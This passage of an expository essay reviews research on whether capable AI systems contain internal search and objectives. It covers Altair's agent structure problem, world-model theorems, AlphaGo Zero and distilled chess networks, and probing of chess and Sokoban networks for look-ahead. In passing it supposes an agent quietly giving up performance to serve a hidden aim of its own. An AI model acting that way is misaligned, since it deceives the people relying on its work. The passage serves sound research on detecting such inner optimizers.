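Flint also doubted that modelling and planning must be separate. He sketched a planner that repeatedly samples possible models of the world and adjusts its plan slightly for each, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. It should arrive at the same plan as a planner with one settled world model, but it needs more computation and never stores such a model. He thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient planners have to keep modelling and planning apart, but nobody in the discussion showed this.

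### Altair's filter for long tables

Alex Altair added a measure of size in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). He divides the world into an environment and a policy, which take turns. The environment sends the policy an observation, and the policy updates its memory and sends back an action that changes the environment. He uses "policy" for whatever is doing the acting, whether or not it is an agent.

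The next step is to run every policy in a large class of environments, score the results, and discard the policies that score below a threshold. The class has to be diverse, because simple policies can pass in easy environments. For instance, if every environment were a maze without loops, "stay against the left wall" would always succeed.

Look-up tables survive that filter, so Altair adds a limit on description length. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so it grows exponentially with time, as Soares's complete plan for the biologist did. With ten possible observations at each step and twenty steps, the number of rows is

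10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰

A network with a trillion weights would have to store more than 100 million rows in each weight. If it handles all those sequences correctly, it must be using a more compact method.

The hoped-for result is a lower bound on agent structure. Let L be the limit on a policy's description length, t the number of steps it has run, and ε the amount by which it falls short of ideal performance. Let s be its degree of agent structure, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. Then there should be some function g such that

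s ≥ g(L, t, ε)

Anyone who knew a network's size, running time and score could then calculate the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. The inequality is trivially true if g is always 0. The hope is that g approaches 1 as the policy runs for longer, performs closer to the ideal and has a tighter limit on its length. The limit must still allow at least one real agent.

No one has proved this, and Altair says it isn't even a conjecture yet, because he hasn't defined most of the objects in it. The degree of structure s is the hardest to define, and the whole claim depends on it. Altair says some policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure, and that he would find a proof of that equally exciting.

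*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* proves one small piece, which is how many correct answers it takes to rule out a pure look-up table. If a program passes N tests whose inputs and outputs are all different, even the most compressed table of those answers takes up at least 2N log₂(2N) bits. A program one million bits long that passes about 31,400 such tests must be something other than a table. For a network with a trillion 16-bit weights, the same formula requires about 200 billion tests. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calls this a "very weak" result of its kind. A commenter objected that almost all real programs mix calculation with look-up, and that it matters far more which calculation a program performs. The objection is a strong one here because the component in the notebook loop could calculate every answer and still have no goal.

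### The notebook loop on both sides of the split

Altair notes that the two halves of his setup are symmetrical, and nothing in the mathematics determines where to draw the line between them. The notebook loop shows how much depends on that choice.

If we treat the component, the program and the notebook together as one policy, its observations are reports from the village and its actions are repairs. This loop does well in many different villages and is far shorter than a look-up table would be, so the bound implies that it has a high degree of agent structure. That is correct, since the loop as a whole has a world model, a search and a goal. But the bound applies to the loop as a single object, and it would be the same if all three were inside one network.

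If we draw the boundary around the component alone, the notebook and the program become part of the environment. The component observes a line, X, and returns two conditions as its action. Nothing physical has changed, so the pump gets repaired just as often and the component earns the same score as the loop did. A bound that gave the component a high degree of agent structure would be false, because the component stores no goal and looks only one step back. To be true, the bound must be weak for environments like this one, which store the goal and run the search for the policy. Such environments make the task easy for a simple policy, as mazes without loops do. Adding villages without a notebook doesn't help, because the component achieves nothing there and fails the performance threshold.

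The argument from length is also much weaker here. The component keeps nothing between questions, so a table that imitates it needs only one row for each possible line, regardless of which lines came before. If the notebook uses 100,000 standard phrases, the table has 100,000 rows, which a modest network could memorize. With free wording, there would again be far too many lines to list, and the component would need a general method, but only for working out what comes immediately before a given condition.

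| | Notebook on the policy side | Notebook on the environment side |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Component, program and notebook | Component alone |
| What it observes | A report from the village | One line of the notebook |
| What it does | Repairs | Names two conditions |
| Rows in an equivalent table | About 1.1 × 10²⁰, for ten possible reports over twenty steps | 100,000, for 100,000 standard phrases |
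| What a true lower bound would imply | A goal and a search somewhere in the loop | No goal in the component |

A proof of the bound would thus support the system reading. It would support the network reading only for networks whose surroundings don't store the goal or do the planning, which excludes most networks in scaffolds. Dovetail suggests that if the conjecture behind the agent structure problem is essentially false, some high-performing systems will be less dangerous because they lack agent structure. Such a system could still do harm as a component of a scaffold with a harmful goal. In the formal setting, the line between agent and environment is given, whereas causal tests for agents are meant to find it by experiment.

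### How a policy's choices reveal a world model

There is a completed theorem about the world model, one of the three parts of an agent. Researchers use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define it precisely as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They prove that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model.

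Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent can see exactly which state it is in. The agent is a fixed rule that maps the history so far and a goal to an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

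In the proof, a tester recovers the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose the tester wants to know the probability p that a leather patch will start a pump with a worn seal. The tester gives the agent the goal of patching a worn pump 100 times and getting either at most r successes or more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two, and an ideal agent chooses whichever is more likely. If p is 0.7, it bets on "more than r" for every r up to 69, and changes to "at most r" when r reaches 70. By trying each value of r and noting where the choice changes, the tester learns that p is about 0.7 without looking inside the agent or waiting for it to patch a pump.

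An imperfect agent may change its bet too early or too late. Richens and colleagues show that the estimate p̂ still satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. So an agent that can manage longer sequences of subgoals must have a more accurate model, even if it fails fairly often. But agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action can choose perfectly even though their choices give no useful bound on any of the probabilities.

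Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The average error of the recovered model still shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for worst-case error.

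### Why the theorem gives no internal objective

In this theorem, the agent receives its goal as an input. The tester recovers the model by giving the agent one goal after another and watching how its choices change. A network whose weights committed it to running pumps wouldn't meet the standard, because it would do badly whenever the goal was to have few successes. The theorem covers only agents that can pursue whatever goal they receive, so they pass something close to the retargeting test by assumption.

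With δ = 0.05, an agent can give up as much as one-twentieth of its best possible chance of success on any goal, and it could do so to serve an aim of its own. The theorem allows for such an aim but provides no evidence that one exists. For the backchaining argument, success at many long tasks can therefore show that an agent knows how the world works, but not that it has an internal objective.

The theorem also concerns the whole policy, the complete rule that turns histories and goals into actions. A card index with enough cards to meet the standard would count as containing a world model, since a tester could recover the probabilities from the cards. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The structure problem remains open by Wentworth's standards, because he wanted distinct internal parts and ruled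 out solutions that assume an environment with no hidden state.

If the notebook loop met the standard, the theorem would imply that the loop contains a world model. The probabilities might be in the component's weights, or they might equally be in a record of past repairs at the back of the notebook, which the program consults before it places a bet. In that case most of the model would be on paper, and saying that "the agent contains a world model" would be true of the loop but misleading about the network.

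### Extensions in 2026

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomizing its actions. The proof for such agents requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

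Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a set of tasks. When the agent can't see the full state of the world, different hidden causes can produce the same observable behaviour, so success no longer reveals the underlying probabilities. The agent's memory must still separate histories that call for different predictions. Nayebi also derives a kind of modularity, which is closer to what Wentworth wanted, but only when the tasks come in separate blocks. He stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes internal distinctions its tasks never test. This seriously limits attempts to prove that capable networks have goals of their own, because a task that supplies the goal doesn't test whether the network already had one.

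Memory is the subject of Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. Suppose that two villages have identical broken pumps, but hard water in one of them ruins leather seals and warm water in the other ruins rubber ones. A mechanic who tested the water last week must still know the result when choosing a seal. Yamin and colleagues calculate how different the agent's memories must be in two such cases, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If the right seal is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one, and the agent always reaches this choice, hardly discounts the future and falls at most 0.05 short of the best possible result, then the difference is at least

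1 − 0.05/0.5 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.8

They conclude that the information "must be encoded internally". But they define memory as any function of the agent's history, and a note about the water on a notebook page fits that definition. If the notebook is part of the agent, the note can be the memory that the theorem requires. If the notebook is part of the environment, the component sees the note when it has to choose a seal, so it can tell the two villages apart and the theorem doesn't require it to remember anything.

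## AlphaGo Zero: search run by a program around the network

AlphaGo Zero, a well-known program from 2017, divides the work in a similar way to the imaginary notebook loop. It plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and the one who controls more of the board wins. DeepMind (2017), the laboratory that built it, announced that AlphaGo Zero had learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

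*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's two main parts. A neural network receives the current position and the seven before it, and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A hand-written program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to look ahead. The program also contains the rules of Go, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished board.

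### One search, step by step

The program builds a tree of possible continuations. For every move a from a position s, it stores the number of times it has tried the move (N), the average value of the positions it found beyond the move (Q), and the probability the network gave the move (P). It then repeats four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, and does the same at each position after that, until it reaches one it has not yet examined. The score is

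   Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

   where ΣN is the total number of tries from that position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the program has seldom tried.
2. **Expansion.** The program adds the new position and its legal moves to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The network processes the new position once. It supplies P for each of the new moves and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).
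4. **Backup.** The program returns along the path it took, adding one to each N and including the new value in each average Q.

Suppose the program has tried 16 continuations from a position. Twelve began with move A (P = 0.6, Q = 0.1), three with move B (P = 0.3, Q = 0.2), and one with a third move that turned out badly. If c = 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 4/13 ≈ 0.28 and B scores 0.2 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.5, so the program tries B again. If that continuation leads to a position worth −0.6 to the player choosing the move, B's average falls to 0. A now scores about 0.29 and B about 0.25, so the program goes back to A.

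During training, AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds in total. At full strength, it then played the move it had tried most often, and kept the part of the tree below that move for its next turn.

### Whether backing up values is backchaining

This search runs forwards from the current position, working out what could follow rather than what must come immediately before a win. It passes values back from the leaves of the tree, but only along moves it has already found. In backchaining, the goal determines which steps the planner considers. AlphaGo Zero is therefore not a backchainer, although it beats the best human players at a game that requires long plans.

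AlphaGo Zero fits the weaker premise that hard problems require a search that uses a represented outcome. When a simulated game ends, the program applies its scoring rule. But most simulations in the opening stop long before then, and the program uses the network's estimate of who will win instead. The search therefore depends on the network for much of its information about the goal, unlike the notebook loop.

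### Two boundaries around the same program

To measure the network's own strength, Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament without the search. It played whichever move it gave the highest probability and earned an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program earned 5,185 with five seconds per move. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of games. If the scale holds over a gap this large, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. It was still a strong player, with a rating close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

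| Question | Network alone | Whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the system store the goal? | The weights contain a learned way to estimate who will win | In the scoring rule and in the network's estimates |
| Where does the search run? | Nowhere visible; any search would have to take place within one pass | In the tree search, which calls the network for each new position |
| What persists between steps? | Only the weights; the program supplies the recent positions each time | The weights, the game so far and the part of the tree below the last move |
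| What did training select? | Weights that predict the search's choices and the winner | Mostly the same, plus a check that the search wins more games with the new weights |

AlphaGo Zero would fail the retargeting test because its search relies on the network's estimate of who will win. Suppose a programmer changes only the scoring rule, so that the player who controls less of the board wins. Near the end of a game, the search would reach finished boards and start selecting moves that serve the new goal. Earlier, it would mostly follow the network's estimates, which would still be higher for positions that win under the old rule, so much of the behaviour would not change to fit the new goal.

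But this failure would not show that the network is an internal optimizer. Its weights contain something close to an objective, while the program runs the visible search over moves. The full program's superhuman play is poor evidence of a search inside the network, because the outside search already explains most of that play. The outside search does not explain how the network plays so well alone.

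### How outside search changes the weights

The network owes its strength to the search. For each position in a self-play game, the program records the share of its tries that went to each move, written π, and later the winner, z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's estimate of the result and p is its list of move probabilities. The first term penalizes wrong estimates of the winner. The second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's choices, and the third, in which θ stands for the weights and c is a small constant, discourages large weights.

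For example, the network might give move A 60% and move B 30%, but the program might spend 25% of its tries on A and 70% on B as it looks ahead. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 25% and 70%. The next search starts from these better proposals, so it can find still better moves, which become the next targets. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way over a three-day run. Training a larger network for 40 days produced the ratings above.

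DeepMind also selected networks by how well the whole program played. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network replaced the best one so far only if the search using the new network won more than 55% of 400 games. A three-day run of 700,000 steps allowed about 700 of these yes-or-no decisions, while each step trained on 2,048 positions with their search results. So nearly all the optimization of the weights came from training the network to predict the search results and the winner.

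Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a search in the surrounding software might reduce the benefit of learning another one inside the network. But AlphaGo Zero's training also creates some pressure to learn one, because it trains the network to predict, in a single pass, which moves 1,600 rounds of search will favour. One way to predict that is to carry out some of the search. The network can't copy the whole procedure, because each round normally includes a full pass through the same network. At most it could learn a search that is much smaller or needs much less computation, and it might instead learn to recognize the kinds of position in which a move tends to work.

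*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program whose network does more of the work. An outside tree search chooses which moves to imagine, and the network, instead of a hand-written simulator, predicts their results, including the rewards. The search therefore gets its information about the goal from the network's weights. This is almost the reverse of the notebook loop, where the goal is outside the component.

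MuZero also shows how much the value of outside search depends on the task. On Atari video games, it performed well even when it chose moves directly from the network's output, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the network "has learned to internalise the benefits of search". Longer searches helped much more in Go. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested how search helps by switching off parts of MuZero's search in eight tasks. Search was most useful during training, where it supplied better targets and experience to learn from. After training, searching during play added little in most tasks but was crucial in Go.

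The search can also depend on the network. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that when MuZero's search explored freely, without the network's move proposals, it failed completely in a lunar landing task and in the Atari game Breakout. An outside search may therefore be useless unless the network has already learned which moves are worth exploring.

### Chess without a search routine

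Researchers have also trained networks to play chess entirely from the results of another program's search. This is a form of distillation, training one system to reproduce the outputs of another. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these 15 billion estimates. To choose a move, a short program uses the network to estimate the value of each legal move and picks the highest. The program still compares options outside the network, but it looks only one move ahead.

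The resulting player reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 against humans in blitz, a fast form of chess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Memorization can't explain its strength, because almost every game soon reaches positions that never appeared in training. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that shows how much search still adds. The entrants included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

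| Player | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | Not tested |
| Stockfish 16, at the setting that supplied the estimates | Not tested | 2,711 |

The figures for AlphaZero and Leela without search come from their networks' move probabilities alone. Both did better when a program compared the networks' estimates of the positions after each legal move, and Leela reached 2,418.

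The distilled player also had trouble finishing games. It gave every forced win a 100% chance of winning, so it might start on a checkmate in three moves, switch to one in five, and keep switching. It kept no record of its earlier moves, so it couldn't follow a plan or detect repeated positions. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule to discourage draws by repetition. When the best five moves all looked almost certain to win, they had Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, choose among them, so the player relied on search to finish some of the games it was winning.

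Later networks are stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one on games that Leela had played with search. On a scale where the 2024 network was rated 2,299, the new one was rated 2,374 when it chose moves directly and 2,466 when a program compared the positions after each legal move. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) advise against calling such networks grandmasters, because nobody has tested them in long games and online ratings tend to be higher than in-person ones.

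Miłosz and colleagues also argue that imitating a search is imperfect training for playing without one, because the search's choices are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't look ahead, and such a player reaches different positions from those in the training games. They trained the Chessformer network further by having it play itself without search. The best version gained about 17 rating points (margin of error about eight), so fixing this mismatch closed little of the gap in a short training run.

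Distillation hasn't made search unnecessary either. Leela, running the Chessformer network with full search, won several computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that learned from one 13.4 times its size. A tenfold increase in outside search raised the smaller network's rating from 2,697 to 2,873, but the smaller network still didn't match the larger one.

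### Taking over the results or the search

These results show that a network can learn to achieve much of what a search achieves, but not that the network itself searches. An apprentice who spends years reading the finished plans in the village notebook might learn that a certain noise in the dry season means the pump needs a new seal, and give good advice without working anything out. Or he might learn to do the notebook's backward search in his head. Either way, he could give the same advice on ordinary pump repairs.

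Playing strength is similarly ambiguous. Miłosz and colleagues found that the Chessformer network solved 99.9% of puzzles that required checkmate in one move but only 58% of those that required it in five. A longer puzzle offers more chances for a mistake, but if the network had made every move as reliably as it found checkmates in one, it would have solved about 99.7% of the five-move puzzles. The network evidently hasn't learned a complete search for checkmate. The decline could come from a short internal search or from learned patterns that become less reliable as the solution gets longer.

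The number of layers is another weak clue. When Ruoss and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed, an eight-layer network solved 79.5% of puzzles and a two-layer one solved 54.7%, but going beyond 16 layers did not help further. A search carried out across layers would need depth, but so would many other calculations, so researchers have to look inside the network, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) does with Leela.

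Distillation can also transfer a goal to a network without transferring a search. A programmer who wanted a conventional chess engine to protect its queen above all else could change how the engine scores positions, and its search would then favor moves that do so. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has no separate scoring rule to edit, because its weights combine knowledge of chess with Stockfish's standard of success. Giving it the new goal would require training it further on new estimates.

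## Look-ahead found inside chess and Sokoban networks

To test whether a network searches internally, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In a chess network and several networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, they found activations that represent future moves and affect the network's current move. This is the best evidence that a trained network can itself contain an optimizer, because the search it points to takes place inside the network. The evidence that these networks also contain an objective is much weaker.

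### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Researchers can use one to test whether a chess network represents the move it will make two turns from now. They run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations and train the probe to predict that move from them. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might compute the move itself. For comparison, researchers train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, or on the raw input. If the probe succeeds only with the trained network, most of the computation needed to predict the move happens in that network rather than in the probe.

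Even then, the network may not use the information. Suppose a mechanic always visits the same villages in the same order. An observer could learn to predict his next stop from the mud on his boots, but the mechanic doesn't use the mud to decide where to go. Cleaning his boots would show this, because he would still go to the same village next.

In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. They can copy in activations from a run on a slightly different input (patching), set activations to zero (ablation), or add a pattern of numbers that represents a particular concept (steering).

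### The third move of a chess puzzle

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from Leela Chess Zero without its usual tree search. The network has 109 million weights in 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass. It learned by distillation from the results of tree searches that used an earlier network. Every layer has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the network stores on a particular square.

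The researchers needed positions where looking ahead would matter, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that the full-strength network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

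For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered the position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker version. Then they ran the network on the original position and replaced its activations on one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. At layer 10, doing this to the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of the odds in its favour) by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination. The most influential of the 61 in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

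The researchers also traced how the information travels between squares through parts of the network called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often moves it from the third move's destination to the first move's, and a single number controls the strength of that link. When they set that number to zero and left about 1.5 million similar numbers unchanged, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

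Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles with longer continuations, Jenner and colleagues cut the links from the third move's destination square, but only in heads for the type of piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while cutting the links in heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network calculates what a rook could do from h4 before a rook is there. That calculation would be less useful to a network that had only memorized what the whole combination looks like.

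A probe that started from the first move's destination predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where they were most likely to find look-ahead, so their figures don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games. In 83% of their puzzles, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. That share was 47% before they filtered the puzzles. The effects were weaker in puzzles where Black's reply lands on a different square. The researchers also followed only one line of play, didn't test whether the network compares several, and couldn't describe the algorithm precisely.

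### Longer lines and forgotten solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* tested whether the same network processes more than one line of play. It used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of a line's first move made the network more likely to choose the alternative, and patching the square of the line's third move often did too. The network therefore processes some of both lines in a single pass, but this doesn't show that it scores each line and picks the better one.

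Probes could also predict the seventh move slightly better from the network than from a random one. The head that moves information back from the third move also moves it back from the fifth, and it responds to the same pattern of captures wherever it occurs in the sequence. The network would behave this way if it reused a general procedure at each step. But the head mattered much less when the first three moves all landed on different squares, and the network seems to process checkmates separately. The results could come from planning or from sophisticated pattern matching.

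Unfamiliar positions might help distinguish the two. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess network with 270 million weights and tested it on positions very different from its training data (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*). It kept choosing legal moves and found good moves in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, a variant that randomizes the pieces' starting positions, it adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs with an explicit search. One would expect these results from a network that mixes general rules with familiar patterns.

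Leela's network may not play the right move even when its look-ahead finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't. Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles, since a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

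The later layers were discarding solutions that earlier layers had found. They shifted towards safe play, while 87.3% of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it recovered 71.7% of the discarded solutions. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 it had previously solved.

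Leela's network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was better after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Comparing the estimates requires running the network separately on each resulting position. A short program outside the network could have done this and picked the better move. In its original pass, the network's choice matched neither its look-ahead nor its own later estimates of who would win, which matters for whether the network is an internal optimizer.

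The training objective doesn't explain the mistake. Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that supplies Leela's training targets, and on average 93.1% of its tries went to the correct move. The network had probably learned a preference for cautious moves that works in ordinary games but fails in these positions.

### Sokoban plans that grow from both ends

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them. A box in a corner is stuck, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playable area.

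*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) trained networks on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving them a planning routine. A recurrent network, which carries some of its activations from one step to the next, did particularly well. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and extra computation before it acts helps it solve more levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) retrained this kind of network and found that the benefit of extra computation appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network had learned to solve more of those without it.

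A search would benefit from extra time, but so might other kinds of computation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction (if any) from which the player would next step onto it and the direction (if any) in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes that used only the network's activations for that square did far better than probes that used the raw picture of the board.

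The predictions for all the squares, drawn as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a route turns out to be blocked and a longer one replaces it. Bush and colleagues also made the player wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games. During the wait, the arrows matched what the player later did more and more closely.

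To test whether the network uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and a pattern pointing towards the long route at the start of that route. The network had to work out the rest of the long route. Changing the third layer's activations in this way made the player take the longer path in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way round in 80.6%. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

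In the successful trials, the player still got all the boxes onto targets. The network therefore "wants" them there in Soares's sense, at least when facing the obstacles in these levels. But Bush and colleagues had changed the player's route without changing the objective.

### How the network extends and erases a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could see the plan without probes. The network they studied stores its activations in 96 grids that match the layout of the board. In a grid for "push right", a high number on a square means a box there will go right. The researchers identified 59 grids that hold parts of routes. Erasing what these grids had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

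The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends each route one square at a time. Going forwards, it marks the square that a box would reach after a push. Going backwards, it marks the square that the box must have come from.
3. When a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps. This gives a different route a chance to grow.
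4. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger marks suppress the weaker ones.

The backward half of the second step is backchaining. If a box must be pushed right onto a target, it must be on the square to the target's left just before the push. The network applies the same rule to that square, and repeats this until the backward route meets the one it is building forwards from the box.

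Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing step by making the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall. The network's marks fade with distance, so it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and spread the marks by 1.2, it could solve levels up to 25 by 25. Strengthening a few weights wouldn't produce longer routes if the network had simply memorized a collection of them.

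The plan persists in the activations from one step to the next, so the search can extend over several passes. Software outside the network has to store the activations between passes, but it returns them unchanged. All the rules for finding a route are in the weights. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar structures.

Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 grids, and they don't know what makes the network switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The network's design may also favour this kind of search, because it repeatedly applies the same small calculation to every square and its neighbours.

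### Whether the plan has a separate objective

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found an agentic mesa-optimizer, an internal optimizer that acts in an environment. They point to the network's planning process and the strength of its marks, which they interpret as something like an estimate of how good each move is. The evidence for planning is strong, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Bush and colleagues didn't need to find one, because they defined planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on them.

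The network's tendency to take short routes is a useful test. In training, the network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for each step. The step penalty favored short routes, and the network usually takes them.

Taufeeque and colleagues created a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They filled in most of both routes in the network's activations, leaving two squares to complete on each. The network chose the longer route, even though its six extra pushes carried a penalty of at least 0.6 points. When they left three squares on the left and two on the right, it chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly each route connected, not on its total length. The researchers found that the activations marking a route don't record its length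 or penalty. Routes grow at a limited speed, so in an ordinary level the shorter one usually connects first, which is why the network prefers short routes.

Ordinary software can work in the same way. A breadth-first search of a maze examines every square one step from the entrance, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit. If every step counts equally, this finds a shortest route without comparing the lengths of complete routes. Most programmers would still say the program searches for the shortest route. If the order of the search counts as explicitly representing an objective, the Sokoban network represents one too. But this makes the definition much weaker, because it no longer requires the system to contain a description of what makes one option better than another.

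Some of the network's 96 grids mainly mark where the targets are, and its backward search starts from the targets. In a limited sense, the network therefore represents an outcome, because these grids describe where the boxes should end up. But it gets the locations from the picture of the board, and its weights determine what to do with them. Moving a target would change the plan but not the objective. To make the network keep boxes away from targets, a researcher would have to change the weights that start routes at the targets, and probably others.

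The strength of the marks isn't a separate objective either, because the marks are the plan. A researcher can't change how the network rates a route and then test whether the plan changes in response, because changing the rating already changes the plan. The network also has an output that estimates future reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably works by counting marked squares. If so, the estimate depends on the plan, and the network doesn't use the estimate to choose a plan.

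Leela outputs its estimate of who will win separately from its move, but the forgotten puzzles show that it can choose a move that leads to a worse estimate. No one has shown that either network searches by consulting an objective stored separately from its plan.

| Question | Leela's network alone | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the system store the goal? | In the weights; one output estimates who will win | The activations mark the targets; the weights make routes lead to them |
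| Where does the search run? | In the layers, during one pass, as far as there is a search | In the layers, often over several passes |
| What persists between steps? | Only the weights | The weights, and the plan in the activations |
| What did training select? | Weights that predict the choices of an outside search and the winner | Weights that get boxes onto targets in few steps |

### Goals that vary and goals that never change

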